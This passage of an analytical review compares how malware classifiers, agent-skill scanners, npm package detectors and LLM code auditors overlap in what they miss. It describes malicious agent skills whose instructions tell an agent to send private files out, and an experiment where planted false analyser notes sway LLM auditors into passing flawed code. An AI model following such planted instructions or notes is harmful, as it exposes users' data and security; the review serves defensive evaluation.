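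With 589 files, the 95% interval is about 92% to 96%, so memorised files are unlikely to explain the rules' high recall. But the test was narrower than the original. It included no new harmless programs, so it didn't measure false alarms on recent software, and it didn't cover Trident's vote or Gemini's direct reading of reports. The training and test files also both came from 2026, so the test doesn't show how well the rules keep working as malware changes.

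### Why each side misses malware

Behaviour-based detection mostly failed when the report contained very little. For all seven sandboxes, the reports on missed malware were much shorter than those on detected malware. Some malware detects that it is in a sandbox and does nothing harmful there, and some crashes before it can do anything. Neither problem affects a classifier that reads the file without running it.

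Saul and colleagues could only include files that had a behaviour report, which probably makes the behaviour-based side of the system look better than it is. They excluded about 13% of the 57,293 malware files in BODMAS because no suitable report was available. In practice, the rules could not have judged these files.

The static classifier had more trouble with *concept drift*, the gradual change in malware after training as new families appear and existing ones change. It missed one program from a family that first appeared four months after training. Several rules caught that program because it behaved like older malware from three other families.

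The monthly results separate families that were present in the training month from new ones. These are the miss rates for six of the twelve months:

| Month | New families' share of malware | Static classifier, known families | Static classifier, new families | Rules with LLM, known families | Rules with LLM, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 50.3% | 5.4% | 24.1% |
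| January 2020 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 34.4% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| April 2020 | 5.2% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| July 2020 | 23.2% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| August 2020 | 9.2% | 14.4% | 18.5% | 5.7% | 13.8% |
| September 2020 | 15.1% | 15.3% | 27.0% | 3.4% | 16.8% |

The static classifier missed more of the new families than the rules did in eleven of the twelve months. Saul and colleagues attribute the rules' better performance over time to this, but in their figures, changes in known families seem to have mattered more. In September 2020, the classifier missed about 17.1% of all malware and the rules with the LLM missed about 5.4%. Known families account for 10.1 points of that 11.6-point gap, and new families for the other 1.5. The pattern was similar in July and August. The monthly miss rates average about 6.8% for the classifier and 5.8% for the rules, but the published yearly figure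 is 6.4% for both, so small differences in these figures are not worth interpreting.

The classifier performed better overall than the rules for the first eight months. Their relative strengths changed over time, so a test covering only the first half of the year would have been a poor measure of what the rules add.

### What the vote reveals about joint misses

Trident's remaining 3.6% of misses may include malware that one side caught, because Trident takes a majority vote, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share that both sides missed. For example, if the static classifier flags a program but no rule matches it and Gemini considers the report harmless, the program gets through by two votes to one, whereas a stack would have stopped it because one layer flagged it.

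The voting rule does limit the joint miss rate, though. The rules with the LLM miss a program when no rule matches, or when a few match and Gemini clears it. If the static classifier also misses the program, there are two votes for "harmless", so Trident misses it too. The joint miss rate therefore can't be higher than 3.6%.

If the two sides failed independently, their joint miss rate would be 6.4% × 6.4%, or about 0.4%. The published figures are consistent with anything from zero to nine times that rate. This means φ could be between −0.07 and 0.53, and the pair could count as 1.21 or more multiplication-equivalent layers. This range is too wide to be of much use, because it includes both the near-independence that Yang found between rules and judges and most of the strong correlations between two judges.

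The limit implies that the rules with the LLM caught at least 2.8 percentage points of the 6.4% of malware that the static classifier missed, or 44% of it. A stack of the two would have a recall of at least 96.4%, but its false alarm rate would be between 0.24% and 0.34%, around ten times Trident's. Trident's lower rate comes from the vote, so it should not be combined with the recall of a stack.

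The monthly results also show some shared difficulty, since both sides usually did worse on new families. For October 2019, multiplying the overall miss rates predicts that both would miss 0.32% of the malware. Assuming independence only within known families and within new ones raises the prediction to 0.60%. Averaged over the year, the prediction rises from about 0.40% to 0.49%. Other shared difficulties could raise the real figure further. Short behaviour reports should make the two sides' misses overlap less, provided that the static classifier performs as well on the programs that produce them as on others.

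Saul and colleagues must have both sides' verdicts on each file, so a two-by-two table for each month would show whether both sides miss the same files, without another experiment. This would be especially useful because running a program in a sandbox can take five minutes or more, and they expect a real product to handle easy files by other means first. The behaviour side would then face a harder selection of files than in their test.

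### A different method or different data

Even a low joint miss rate would not show that the LLM was responsible for it. Trident gives its static classifier a description of the file, and gives its rules and LLM a record of what the program did. Two conventional classifiers given these different inputs might also miss different malware.

The other checks in the results table read the same behaviour reports without an LLM, which helps to separate the two explanations. Neurlux caught 92.5% of the malware, about one point less than the rules with the LLM, so much of the malware can be detected from these reports without an LLM. But Neurlux raised four times as many false alarms, and the two simpler classifiers did worse on both measures. Because the thresholds differ, it is unclear how far their recall would fall at a false alarm rate of 0.24%.

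The checks' performance over time is better evidence for the LLM. In the first six months, Neurlux was slightly ahead of the rules on F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. In the last six months, Neurlux and the simpler classifiers fell behind the rules, which remained steady. All of them had the same reports and the same training month, so behaviour data alone doesn't protect a check from drift. This matters for overlap because the static classifier's misses were concentrated in those later months, when Neurlux was also getting worse.

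Saul and colleagues suggest that an LLM's general knowledge lets it ignore accidental patterns. In an older set of sandbox reports, for instance, the word "Spotify" happened to appear only in the malware reports, so a classifier trained on them would learn to treat it as a warning sign. An LLM can identify Spotify as a music service.

Hindsight could also explain the result. Gemini wrote its rules from 2019 malware but had learned from text published as late as January 2025, so it may have known which techniques would remain common in 2020, an advantage Neurlux didn't have. The 2026 test doesn't rule out hindsight, because Gemini wrote its rules for that test from malware of the same period as the test files. A fair test would have an LLM write rules today and apply them to malware that appears over the following year.

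Fresh data also helps a conventional check considerably. When Saul and colleagues retrained the static classifier every month, adding expert labels for 1% of the previous month's files, its recall rose from 93.6% to 95.8%, a gain of 2.2 points compared with Trident's 2.8. Trident avoids this labelling work, but a company that already retrains its classifier should expect a smaller benefit from it. Saul and colleagues did not test the rules together with the retrained classifier, so it is unknown how much the rules would add.

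Earlier studies without LLMs differ on how much behaviour data adds. Dambra and colleagues trained classifiers on 67,000 malware files from 670 families and found that static features worked better than behaviour data, and that adding behaviour data to them helped only marginally. Performance suffered particularly when behaviour was missing from the reports. *Integration of Static and Dynamic Analysis for Malware Family Classification* (2019) found that a neural network did better with both types of feature than with either alone. However, the network was identifying which family a malware file belonged to, not whether a file was malicious.

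The result from Dambra and colleagues is only weak evidence that the LLM is the source of Trident's gain. They put both types of feature into one classifier and drew their main training and test files from the same families, with no later period in which the static features could become outdated. Trident's behaviour side helped least under those conditions.

The most direct way to remove the difference in data is to have an LLM and conventional checks examine the same file. VirusTotal did something close to this when it ran Code Insight, its LLM-based analysis, on 9,981 Apple programs that it received for the first time on one day in October 2025 (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025, *Reversing at Scale*). The LLM worked from the program files alone, with no access to earlier detections. It found several pieces of malware that no antivirus engine had flagged, including one that steals passwords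 on iPhones, and helped identify 30 false alarms by the engines.

This shows that an LLM can catch malware that every engine misses, even without a behaviour report. It doesn't give a joint miss rate, because malware that both the LLM and the engines missed would have gone unnoticed. Finding it would require independently examining at least a sample of the files that nothing flagged.

Microsoft's tests of an LLM agent give some reason to expect that LLMs struggle with the same malware as other automated tools. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes the agent, which takes programs apart with the tools that human analysts use. On a public collection of Windows drivers, the agent caught 83% of the malicious ones and raised false alarms on 2% of the harmless ones. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools had been unable to classify, it caught only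 26% of the malware, with a false alarm rate of 4%.

The agent's miss rate was 17% on the first collection and 74% on the second, which held files the conventional tools had failed to classify. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first collection contained only drivers and the second contained whatever was waiting for an expert. The conventional tools also hadn't quite missed the unclassified files, since they had left them for a person to examine instead of passing them as harmless. A fair comparison would require the agent's results on a random sample of all the files that reach Microsoft, including those its other tools classify easily.

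## Packages and agent skills: what scanner disagreement shows

ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons for AI agents, runs three scanners on nearly everything it publishes. This avoids the selection problem in Microsoft's test, where the LLM agent received only files that other tools couldn't classify. The three scanners seldom flag the same add-on, but they can still miss the same attacks. Two researchers had people label a small sample and found that the scanners had missed more of the same add-ons than they would if their misses were independent.

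### Agent skills and ClawHub's scanners

An *agent skill* is a folder containing a text file that explains in ordinary language how an AI agent should do a task. The folder may also contain scripts. The agent loads the instructions in the text file when they seem relevant to a task, then follows them using whatever access it has to files, commands and accounts. A skill can therefore do harm through a malicious script or through the instructions alone, such as an instruction to send private files to a stranger.

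ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published the scanners' results for 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. Only about 10% of the skills contained code files. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

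The first scanner is VirusTotal, which runs dozens of antivirus engines. The second is ClawHub's own static analysis, which searches a skill's text and code for risky patterns such as exposed passwords. The third is NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines fixed checks with an LLM that compares a skill's stated purpose with what it could do.

This comparison mixes conventional and model-based checks. The static scanner is deterministic, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, but SkillSpector is a hybrid, and VirusTotal may be one too. VirusTotal (2026) announced in February that its Code Insight feature would use Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read whole OpenClaw skills. ClawHub's *Clawdhub* (2026), the registry's page for one skill, shows a VirusTotal result from May that is a written assessment of the skill's instructions, which no antivirus signature would produce. Koc and colleagues nevertheless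 describe VirusTotal as a source of signatures and reputation data.

### What the scanners flagged

SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged. This overlap was at most 10.4%. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three scanners, and 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by just one.

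The flags also differed by type of risk. ClawScan, an LLM-based reviewer, gives each skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" means someone should review the skill before trusting it, not that it is harmful.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
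| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners inspect different layers. VirusTotal finds malware in the bundled files, while SkillSpector finds instructions that give an agent too much power or don't disclose what they do. A registry that relied on one scanner would miss everything that scanner misses, so they recommend using several.

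The division is plausible, but the low overlap supports it less than it appears to. SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills as static analysis did. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged, the overlap would have been only 13.5%, so the observed 10.4% is fairly close to the maximum. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, and the odds ratio between the two scanners' flags is 4.4. Koc and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.08 for this pair, but the unequal flag rates limit it to at most 0.14.

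The 81.9% figure has a similar explanation. If the three scanners had flagged skills independently at these rates, about 87% of flagged skills would have had only one flag. The scanners' flags therefore overlap slightly more than they would by chance.

SkillSpector flagged a third of the clean skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. A scanner that concentrates on instructions might well miss bundled malware, but that doesn't explain why it would flag malicious skills less often than clean ones. One possible reason is that Koc and colleagues counted a missing or failed scan as "not flagged". SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, so it may never have assessed some of the malicious ones.

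### Why few shared flags can hide many shared misses

Suppose two scanners check 1,000 skills. Each flags 60, and they have 10 flags in common, so their overlap is 9%. These numbers are compatible with two very different situations:

- All 110 flagged skills are harmful and the other 890 are harmless. Each scanner misses 50 harmful skills, but never the same ones, so nothing harmful gets past both.
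- Only 50 skills are harmful. Both scanners catch the same 10 and miss the same 40, and all their other flags are false alarms. The second scanner adds nothing.

Both cases produce the same flags. To tell them apart, we would need to know which flags are correct and which attacks, if any, are among the skills that neither scanner flagged. In ClawHub's data, neither scanner flagged 31,853 skills, nearly half of the registry.

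False alarms are probably very common among these flags. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another registry, Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 72% of those had only one flag and just 33 had all five. The researchers then had an LLM reassess 2,887 cases in which both a Cisco scanner and their own LLM-based analyser had flagged a skill, using the software project the skill came from as context. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the projects and judged them all harmless.

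The LLM saw only a few hundred lines from each project, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a harmless-looking project around a harmful skill. The true share of harmful skills may therefore be higher than 0.52%. But it would have to be many times higher for most of these flags to be correct, even though two scanners agreed on them. Two scanners can both raise false alarms, whether they flag the same skill or different ones.

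Flag rates also change quickly. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had assessed in the data Holzbauer and colleagues collected in early 2026, and 8% in the 31 May snapshot. Any overlap calculated from flags would have changed with the flag rate, whether or not VirusTotal had become better at finding harmful skills. The set of scanners has also changed since then. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now lists SkillSpector, ClawScan's own analysis and a scanner from Tencent, but not VirusTotal.

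### Reference labels that depend on the scanners

Treating ClawScan's 206 malicious verdicts as the truth would make the three scanners appear to fail almost independently. All three failed to flag 50 of these skills, a joint miss rate of 24.3%, and multiplying their individual miss rates predicts 22.1%.

The calculation is circular because the agent behind ClawScan sees the output of all three scanners before it gives its verdict, according to OpenClaw's blog. If a VirusTotal flag makes the agent more likely to judge a skill malicious, the skills VirusTotal catches are more likely to enter the reference set than the ones it misses, and its miss rate will look too low. If the agent never judged a skill malicious without a flag from at least one scanner, the joint miss rate would be zero however bad the scanners were. ClawScan did judge 50 unflagged skills malicious, using information such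 as where they came from, so the effect is only partial, but its size is unknown.

Harmful skills that both the scanners and ClawScan passed are labelled clean, so they don't count as misses, even though they matter most for a joint miss rate. ClawScan and SkillSpector both use LLMs, which makes them more likely to pass some of the same skills.

Koc and colleagues call their labels a "silver standard" and warn that agreement between SkillSpector and ClawScan may reflect their shared reliance on LLMs. They argue that their findings about disagreement don't depend on the verdicts being right. This holds for the overlap figures, but not for the split between malware and risky instructions. ClawHub treats SkillSpector's findings as advice rather than accusations, so a reviewer that follows this policy will tend to call a skill "suspicious" if it has only SkillSpector findings, whatever the skill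 contains.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem when combining 13 public collections of skills. It did not accept a scanner's verdict as proof that a skill was malicious or harmless, and it excluded 34 skills that had conflicting labels across collections. This left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills, on which the paper tested three ready-made skill scanners. The configurations that rarely flagged harmless skills caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones, while the more sensitive scanner raised many false alarms.

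### Skills that people flagged and no scanner did

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had people judge skills from ClawHub, including ones that none of ClawHub's own scanners had flagged. In June 2026, VirusTotal, static analysis and an LLM-based scanner all had results for 61,990 skills and disagreed on 23,702 of them. Xiong and Zhang kept only skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy from March, so that the reviewers would read what the scanners had read. That left a pool of 276 skills, including 122 that at least one scanner had flagged and 154 that none had.

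Xiong and Zhang sampled 80 of the flagged skills and 100 of the unflagged ones. Two reviewers with experience in software security labelled all 180 independently, without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their differences by discussion. The reviewers flagged 69 and passed 111. To estimate rates for the whole pool, Xiong and Zhang weighted each labelled skill by the number of skills it represented, which averaged about one and a half for the unflagged skills in the sample.

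The reviewers flagged a weighted 24.16% of the skills that no scanner flagged, or about 37 of the 154. The scanners' published error rates imply that about 107 of all 276 skills should have been flagged. The joint miss rate was therefore about 37/107, or 35%.

| Scanner | Sensitivity (share caught) | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based scanner | 61.06% | 38.9% | 18.7% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 74.9% | 15.5% |
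| Static analysis | 21.67% | 78.3% | 4.6% |
| All three, if independent | 77% | 23% | 34% |
| All three, observed | about 65% | about 35% | about 31% |

Together, the three scanners let through about 1.5 times as many skills as they would if their verdicts were independent. They count as about 2.15 multiplication-equivalent layers, compared with 1.92 for complete overlap and 3 for independence. This places them 22% of the way from complete overlap to independence. That figure is within the range Yang found for pairs of LLM judges and far below the range for rules paired with a judge.

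VirusTotal and static analysis added little coverage to the LLM-based scanner. On its own, the LLM-based scanner missed about 42 of the 107 skills. The other two caught four or five of those, whereas scanners with the same miss rates but independent errors would have caught about 17. They also added about 20 false alarms. A skill flagged only by VirusTotal or static analysis was no more likely to warrant a flag than a skill that no scanner had flagged.

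These figures depend on very few cases. Sampling 100 of the 154 unflagged skills leaves an error of roughly five percentage points around 24.16%, so between about 29 and 45 skills in the pool got past every scanner. Across this range, the joint miss rate stays above the rate predicted if the scanners failed independently. The estimate of added coverage is less certain, because changing a few labels could double it or reduce it to zero. The pool is also less than half a percent of the registry and contains only skills that had not changed since March, so the 24.16% should not be applied to the roughly 37,000 other unflagged skills.

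Reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look at, such as a risk to privacy or money. This standard covers more than malice, and antivirus engines were not built to find most such concerns, so most of the joint misses are not undetected malware. They may be a good measure of whether ClawHub's scanners can replace human review, but not of whether the scanners stop attacks.

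It is also unclear which LLM-based scanner this was. It flagged between 35% and 37% of skills, which is closer to ClawScan's rate than to SkillSpector's 49%. ClawScan had called 38% suspicious or malicious three weeks earlier. If the scanner was ClawScan, it may have received the other scanners' findings before classifying the skills, which would help explain why those scanners added so little to its results.

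Adding an LLM to a conventional scanner doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *The Devil Wears Markdown*, a study of skill scanners published in November 2026, tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills and flagged 33 of the harmless ones. With a small LLM switched on, it caught about 68 and flagged 40. A stack that flags everything any of its checks flags can't catch fewer malicious skills than one of those checks alone. The drop must therefore come from how the scanner combines its findings or from how the researchers converted them into verdicts, which they did differently for the two versions.

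### Rules, trained classifiers and LLMs on npm packages

Labelled collections of ordinary software packages are much larger. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry. They chose the harmless packages from the most downloaded because popular packages cause more false alarms.

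Five of the detectors are enough to compare the main methods. GuardDog uses rules to find signs of malware, such as suspicious installation scripts or private data flowing to the network. SAP and MalPacDetector are classifiers trained on fixed features. SocketAI uses an LLM to judge the code in three rounds. IntelGuard uses an LLM to compare the code with similar examples of known malware, drawn from over 8,000 threat reports. Both LLM-based detectors ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which is well behind the best models of 2026. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description.

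| Detector | Method | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | LLM with examples | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Rules | 10.1% | 2.5% |
| MalPacDetector (its best version) | Trained classifier | 26.2% | 1.3% |
| SAP (random forest version) | Trained classifier | 33.7% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | LLM alone | 55.6% | 0.7% |

Guo and colleagues also report, for some pairs of detectors, the share of malware that at least one of the two flags. The remaining share, which both miss, is the pair's joint miss rate.

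| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | False alarm rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog + IntelGuard | 0.6% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| GuardDog + SocketAI | 5.6% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| IntelGuard + MalPacDetector | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| IntelGuard + SAP | 2.1% | 5.1% | 1.5% |

GuardDog, the best rule-based detector, and IntelGuard, the best LLM-based one, miss about four times as many of the same packages as they would if their misses were independent. GuardDog catches 90% of all malware but only 58% of what IntelGuard misses. The pair counts as 1.44 layers, 38% of the way from complete overlap to independence. The pairs in the table were among the best performers, so it probably under-represents pairs that overlap heavily.

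GuardDog and SocketAI together do slightly better than independent detectors would, and the reasons for SocketAI's misses suggest why. SocketAI reads at most 20 files per package, and one of its three rounds instructs the LLM to challenge its earlier suspicions, which often leads it to reverse a correct verdict. Neither problem has much to do with whether one of GuardDog's rules matches. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse problem in 13 LLMs, which caught most malware but often flagged safe packages.

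IntelGuard adds more to GuardDog than SocketAI does, even though SocketAI is more independent of GuardDog. Of the 647 packages that GuardDog misses, IntelGuard catches about 481 and SocketAI catches 335.

False alarms also matter when choosing which scanners to combine. Adding GuardDog to IntelGuard catches about 230 more malicious packages but flags 150 more harmless ones. Adding MalPacDetector instead catches about 220 more, with around 100 more false alarms. SAP adds only about 70 catches but roughly three false alarms, so a team with no time to investigate alerts might prefer it. The static version of Packj flags any package that uses sensitive system functions. It misses only 1.3% of malware, but combining it with GuardDog lowers the share of flags that are correct from 97% to 50%.

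Similar features can make two detectors nearly redundant even when their classifiers differ. Two versions of SAP use the same 140 features, but one is a decision tree and the other is a random forest. Guo and colleagues found that the two versions missed almost the same set of packages and that combining them brought no improvement. Cerebro and MalPacDetector, two trained classifiers that use different features, worked well together. Guo and colleagues conclude that the detection mechanism matters more than whether a tool is rule-based, trained or LLM-based.

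Their measure of how well two detectors complement each other, McNemar's χ², is less convincing. It compares the number of packages that only the first detector gets right with the number that only the second gets right. Two detectors that each missed 100 packages, with none in common, would score zero, even though each would catch everything the other missed. A high score mainly shows that one detector makes more mistakes than the other. The joint miss rates above are a better guide.

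The labels are better than ClawHub's, since three experts reviewed every malicious package, but they are not fully independent of the detectors. The experts read only the parts of each package that GuardDog and another rule-based tool, OSSGadget, had flagged. They removed 1,367 packages in which they found nothing clearly malicious. If some of those contained malicious code that neither tool had flagged, removing them excluded attacks that GuardDog missed, including any that IntelGuard would also have missed. Many of the remaining packages reuse the same malicious code under different names, so the number of distinct attacks is far below 6,420.

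Some types of attack are hard for both rules and LLMs. GuardDog catches more than 94% of packages that steal data but only 27% of those that tamper with web pages. IntelGuard's rates for the same two types are 98.5% and 62.5%. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the detectors examining code that runs on a server, whereas the tampering happens in the user's browser. A more capable LLM given the same code might not help much.

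## Source code flaws: LLM auditors and static analysers

Unlike the deliberately harmful code in a malicious package, most security flaws in ordinary software are mistakes, such as forgetting to check a value that an outsider can set. Developers search for these mistakes with static analysers and, increasingly, LLM auditors. A miss here is a flaw that a tool fails to report. Developers also often feed one tool's output into the other, which can make the tools' errors depend on each other even if they would otherwise be independent.

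### How each kind of tool finds a flaw

Many static analysers follow data through a program. *QLPro* (2025) defines a *source* as a point where untrusted data enters, and a *sink* as an operation that such data could make dangerous. In a web application, `getParameter()` may read text that a visitor typed, and `executeQuery()` may send text to a database. If the analyser finds a path from this source to this sink with no step that makes the text safe, it warns that a visitor might be able to run database commands. Analysers search for memory leaks in a similar way, by looking for paths on which a program reserves memory and never releases it.

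The analyser needs a specification of which functions are sources, sinks and safeguards, and it can't report a path that ends in a function it doesn't recognise. It also has trouble determining whether a safeguard works. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a program that checks a web address against a list of permitted ones and then decodes it. An analyser can detect the check, but usually can't determine whether it still holds for the decoded address.

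An LLM auditor doesn't need such a list. A general agent like Codex or Claude Code searches the project for relevant functions, opens files and reasons about what the code does. It can often infer a function's purpose from its name and contents, but it may never open the file that contains the flaw.

### Known flaws in whole projects

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found LLMs and analysers make different errors. Most tests of LLMs used single functions, so the models did not have to find the right file. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four static analysers, two general agents and five specialised LLM tools on whole projects with 265 known flaws of eight types, including memory leaks and several kinds of injection. The general agents were Codex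 with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and neither model was among the strongest by late 2026.

| Tool | Kind | C and C++ flaws found | Java flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General agent | 65 of 110 (59%) | 127 of 155 (82%) |
| Codex | General agent | 66 of 110 (60%) | 99 of 155 (64%) |
| INFERROI | Specialised LLM tool | – | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| IRIS | Specialised LLM tool | – | 33 of 105 (31%) |
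| LLMDFA | Specialised LLM tool | – | 1 of 39 (3%) |
| RepoAudit | Specialised LLM tool | 2 of 110 (2%) | – |
| KNighter | Specialised LLM tool | 0 of 110 | – |
| CodeQL | Static analyser | 15 of 110 (14%) | 22 of 155 (14%) |
| SpotBugs | Static analyser | – | 23 of 155 (15%) |
| Semgrep | Static analyser | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 (7%) |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Static analyser | 0 of 110 | – |

The totals differ because some tools cover only some types of flaw. The specialised tools' results come from running them with GPT-5.4, which did not substantially improve their recall over the older models they were built for. Li and colleagues conclude that the tools' fixed workflows limit them more than the model does.

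The LLM-based tools found many flaws that nothing else found, and they also found most of what the static analysers found. CodeQL found at most three flaws that the other tools missed, all in path traversal, a type of flaw that lets an outsider reach files they shouldn't.

About this much overlap would be expected even if the two tools missed flaws independently, so it isn't evidence that CodeQL adds nothing. Claude Code found 44 of the 49 path traversal flaws, so it would be expected to find about 90% of the flaws an independent analyser found. CodeQL found 16, of which about 1.6 would be expected to be among the five that Claude Code missed. If three of CodeQL's findings were indeed unique to it, it caught at least three of those five. The numbers are tiny, but they give no sign that the two tools miss the same flaws.

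Li and colleagues also ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects or modules. Nobody knows how many flaws this code contains, so the researchers measured the *false discovery rate*, the share of warnings that are wrong. Codex labelled 6,442 warnings as right or wrong, and people checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94%.

| Tool | Warnings | False discovery rate, C and C++ | False discovery rate, Java |
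|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 44 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 131 | 74% | 82% |
| CodeQL | 6,874 | 86% | 77% |

The other analysers had rates between 86% and 100%, and the specialised LLM tools with GPT-5.4 had rates between 79% and 100%. People checked up to five warnings of each label per tool and project, enough to cover most of Codex's 44. This check matters because Codex labelled its own warnings, which would normally make its low rate suspect.

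A tool with a low false discovery rate can still miss most of the flaws. In the C and C++ projects, 102 of the 729 CodeQL warnings in the sample were labelled genuine, compared with 34 from Codex and Claude Code together. Even if each of those 34 matched a different CodeQL warning, 68 would remain that neither agent reported. Several warnings can describe one flaw, and 72 of the 102 came from a single project, so the 68 warnings can't be counted as 68 separate flaws. The gap still suggests that CodeQL adds more on current code than on the benchmark. One possible reason is that developers had already run analysers on the benchmark projects and fixed what they found, so the flaws that later became public were ones that analysers miss. CodeQL's extra coverage came with 627 wrong warnings in the same sample.

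### What both kinds fail to recognise

The most important shared cause of misses was incomplete knowledge of what library functions do when a project calls them. In one case, a Linux function reserved memory with `nlmsg_new` and returned early without releasing it. Codex and Claude Code searched the file of more than 17,000 lines, but neither recognised that `nlmsg_new` reserves memory. RepoAudit and KNighter also missed the leak.

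Li and colleagues tested this explanation by giving four tools a complete list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project.

| Tool | Leaks found without the list (of 50) | Leaks found with the list (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit | 0 | 24 |

Both kinds of tool missed leaks because they lacked the same information. The list cut Claude Code's misses from ten to two. Adding CodeQL instead would have cut them to seven at best, because CodeQL found only three leaks without the list. However, this list was perfect, and a team would have to compile its own.

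Li and colleagues also classified the causes of 5,896 false alarms. About 63% came from treating a harmless operation as relevant to security, and 15% from losing track of data as it passed between functions or files. Both kinds of tool made these errors. By their counts, only LLM tools strayed from their instructions, and this caused just four false alarms. Both kinds of tool followed impossible paths through the code and overlooked safeguards, although Li and colleagues attribute these errors to LLM tools. Impossible paths caused 16% of CodeQL's false alarms, about the same share as for RepoAudit with its original model.

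Difficulty with large files is a better candidate for a weakness that only LLM auditors have. The flaws that Codex and Claude Code missed tended to be in larger files. File size had little effect on IRIS and INFERROI, which use conventional analysis to reduce the code to a more compact form.

### Four flaws in WordPress plugins

Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) had a similar result in a much smaller study, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*. They ran six LLMs on four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw, using five prompts three times each. The free edition of Semgrep found none of the four flaws, and the LLMs together found three.

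Four flaws are too few to estimate either tool's recall. The exact 95% interval is 0% to 60% for Semgrep and 19% to 99% for the LLMs. Neef and colleagues also note that better rules might have helped Semgrep. The LLMs' total of three flaws combines many runs, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found the known flaw in only 63% of its runs. Two of the five prompts named the type of flaw to look for. The study also can't show whether the misses are correlated, because Semgrep missed all four flaws, which leaves φ undefined and makes the joint miss rate equal to the LLMs' miss rate.

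All six models missed the fourth flaw in all 90 runs. The plugin makes a visitor's text safe and later alters it in a way that can undo the protection. Models that examined this code judged it harmless because the text had already been made safe. OpenAI describes the same difficulty for static analysers. The flaw also requires a setting that is off by default, which may have contributed to the models missing it.

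### When the LLM reads the analyser's notes

So far the tools have worked separately. If the LLM receives the analyser's findings, it may simply accept them and repeat the analyser's mistakes. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how often this happens using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a version with a known flaw and the fixed version. They also wrote their own analyser, whose notes describe each risky operation in a function, such as reading from a list, and state which conditions are certain to hold at that point and which concerns remain.

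Liu and Gao then planted two kinds of false note:

- A *false assurance* went with a function that still had its flaw. It replaced the true concern with an invented guarantee that cited a specific line. For example, one note claimed that line 12 checked a value, when line 12 only contained a return statement.
- A *false alarm* went with a function that developers had fixed. It claimed that the check added by the fix was missing or gave no protection.

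An LLM could disprove either kind by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared the verdicts with those the same model gave when it had true notes about the same operations, so any difference came from the notes being false and not from their presence. They tested eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. These are the results for the first four:

| Model | Flawed functions caught: true notes → false assurance | Fixed functions cleared: true notes → false alarm |
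|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances made deepseek-chat miss significantly more flaws. The drop in detection for deepseek-v4-pro was similar, but it rests on only 29 functions. False alarms led the models to clear more of the fixed functions, contrary to what we might expect. A claim that a check was missing led them to look for it, and they usually found it.

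Liu and Gao recorded their prediction that false assurances would sway verdicts more than false alarms before testing it on seven further models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 percentage points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". Four of the seven models caught significantly fewer flaws after a false assurance, with drops of 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

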